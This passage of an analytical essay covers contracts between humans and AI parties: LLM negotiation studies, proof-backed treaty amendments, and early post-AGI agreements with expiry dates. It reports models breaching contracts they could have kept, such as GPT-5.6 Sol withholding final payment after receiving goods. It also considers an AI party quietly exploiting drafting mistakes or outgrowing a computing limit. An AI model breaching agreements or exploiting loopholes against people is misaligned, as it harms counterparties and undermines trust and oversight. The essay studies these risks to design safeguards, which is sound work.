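The code and prose contracts each covered about 2.6 of the four squares that players needed, so the players still had to trade. They traded less with prose contracts, and gave the contract as the reason for 94% of refusals, compared with 74% with code. Players with prose contracts seem to have thought the conversation had settled more than it had. But only the code version gave players a final text to approve, which may account for part of its advantage. Wyse and colleagues also caution that code may do worse where people can't foresee every outcome.

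*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested models in a less predictable setting. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated supply contracts in prose, to be carried out over 11 weeks of changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models never included terms for what to do if something went wrong unless prompted, and the terms they then added did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

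The models also broke contracts they could have kept. With a partner that complied as long as they did, they breached the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. Breaches were about as common when the contracts were easier to satisfy. The models had instructions to maximise their own gains. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again, greatly reduced breaches.

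A program that released the payment on delivery would have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's trick, but it could still have enforced a bad bargain that nobody could revise. The experiment didn't allow renegotiation, so it doesn't show whether models would repair a faulty contract or exploit the chance to change it.

### Amending the text and renewing the proof

An amendment changes what the formal text allows from *F* to a new set *F′*. If it only loosens the text, the existing proof remains useful, because everything the AI party's program does lies within *F* and therefore within *F′*:

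> P ⊆ F ⊆ F′

If the amendment tightens the text, the AI party may need a new program as well as a new proof. For the computing clause, it can prepare a fallback program and its proof before signature, and switch to that program whenever the consent exception is under revision. Because the fallback never uses the exception, it stays at or below 1,000 units a day and satisfies every version of the clause that changes only the exception.

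If the treaty refers to "the current version" of Mathlib, a later change to a library definition may also change what a clause means without an amendment. The parties should therefore sign a fixed copy of everything the text depends on, including the proof checker, and deposit it with someone neither side controls.

Either party should be free to propose a correction, but the AI party's proposals are new drafts from an interested drafter and need as careful an audit as the original. It could propose hundreds in a month, so the treaty should limit their number. It should also require each proposal to come with a proof of how far its effects reach. Suppose the AI party says that an amendment affects only periods when the council has fewer than five members. It would then have to prove:

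> ∀h. (the council always has at least 5 members in h) → (h ∈ F ↔ h ∈ F′)

Here h is a complete history of requests, consents and council membership. The formula means that the old and new texts give the same answer for every history in which the council never falls below five members, so the auditors can concentrate on those in which it does.

The treaty could let the arbiter decide whether the formal text departs from the prose, so that a party that benefits from a mistake cannot block its correction. It could also reward a party for reporting a mistake in its own favour by applying the correction only from then on. If the party knew about the mistake and quietly used it, the correction would apply from the beginning and the past use would become a breach. People would have to show that the party knew, which is easier when it has used the same odd case repeatedly.

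### Early agreements and expiry dates

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will come out ahead. In its example, two great powers each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side values resources by their order of magnitude. The gamble is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed

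> √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

whereas an even split would give each 5,000. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92%, it prefers the gamble to an even split.

If an AI party's prospects improve every year, people might get better terms by signing early. But an early treaty would fix terms that people wrote when they understood the least, and its monitoring would be largely untested. Forethought considers expiry dates, limits on which resources an agreement covers, and conditions that would void it.

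An expiry date on the whole computing clause would be dangerous for the human side. If renegotiation failed, the limit would disappear, and the AI party might by then be strong enough to prefer that. Letting only the consent exception expire, say every two years, would be safer. If renegotiation then failed, the AI party would still be limited to 1,000 units a day. The AI party could ask for human promises to work the same way, so that a duty to supply computing continued while any exception to it lapsed. It would also have reason to refuse a permanent limit unless the treaty set out the conditions under which people would raise it.
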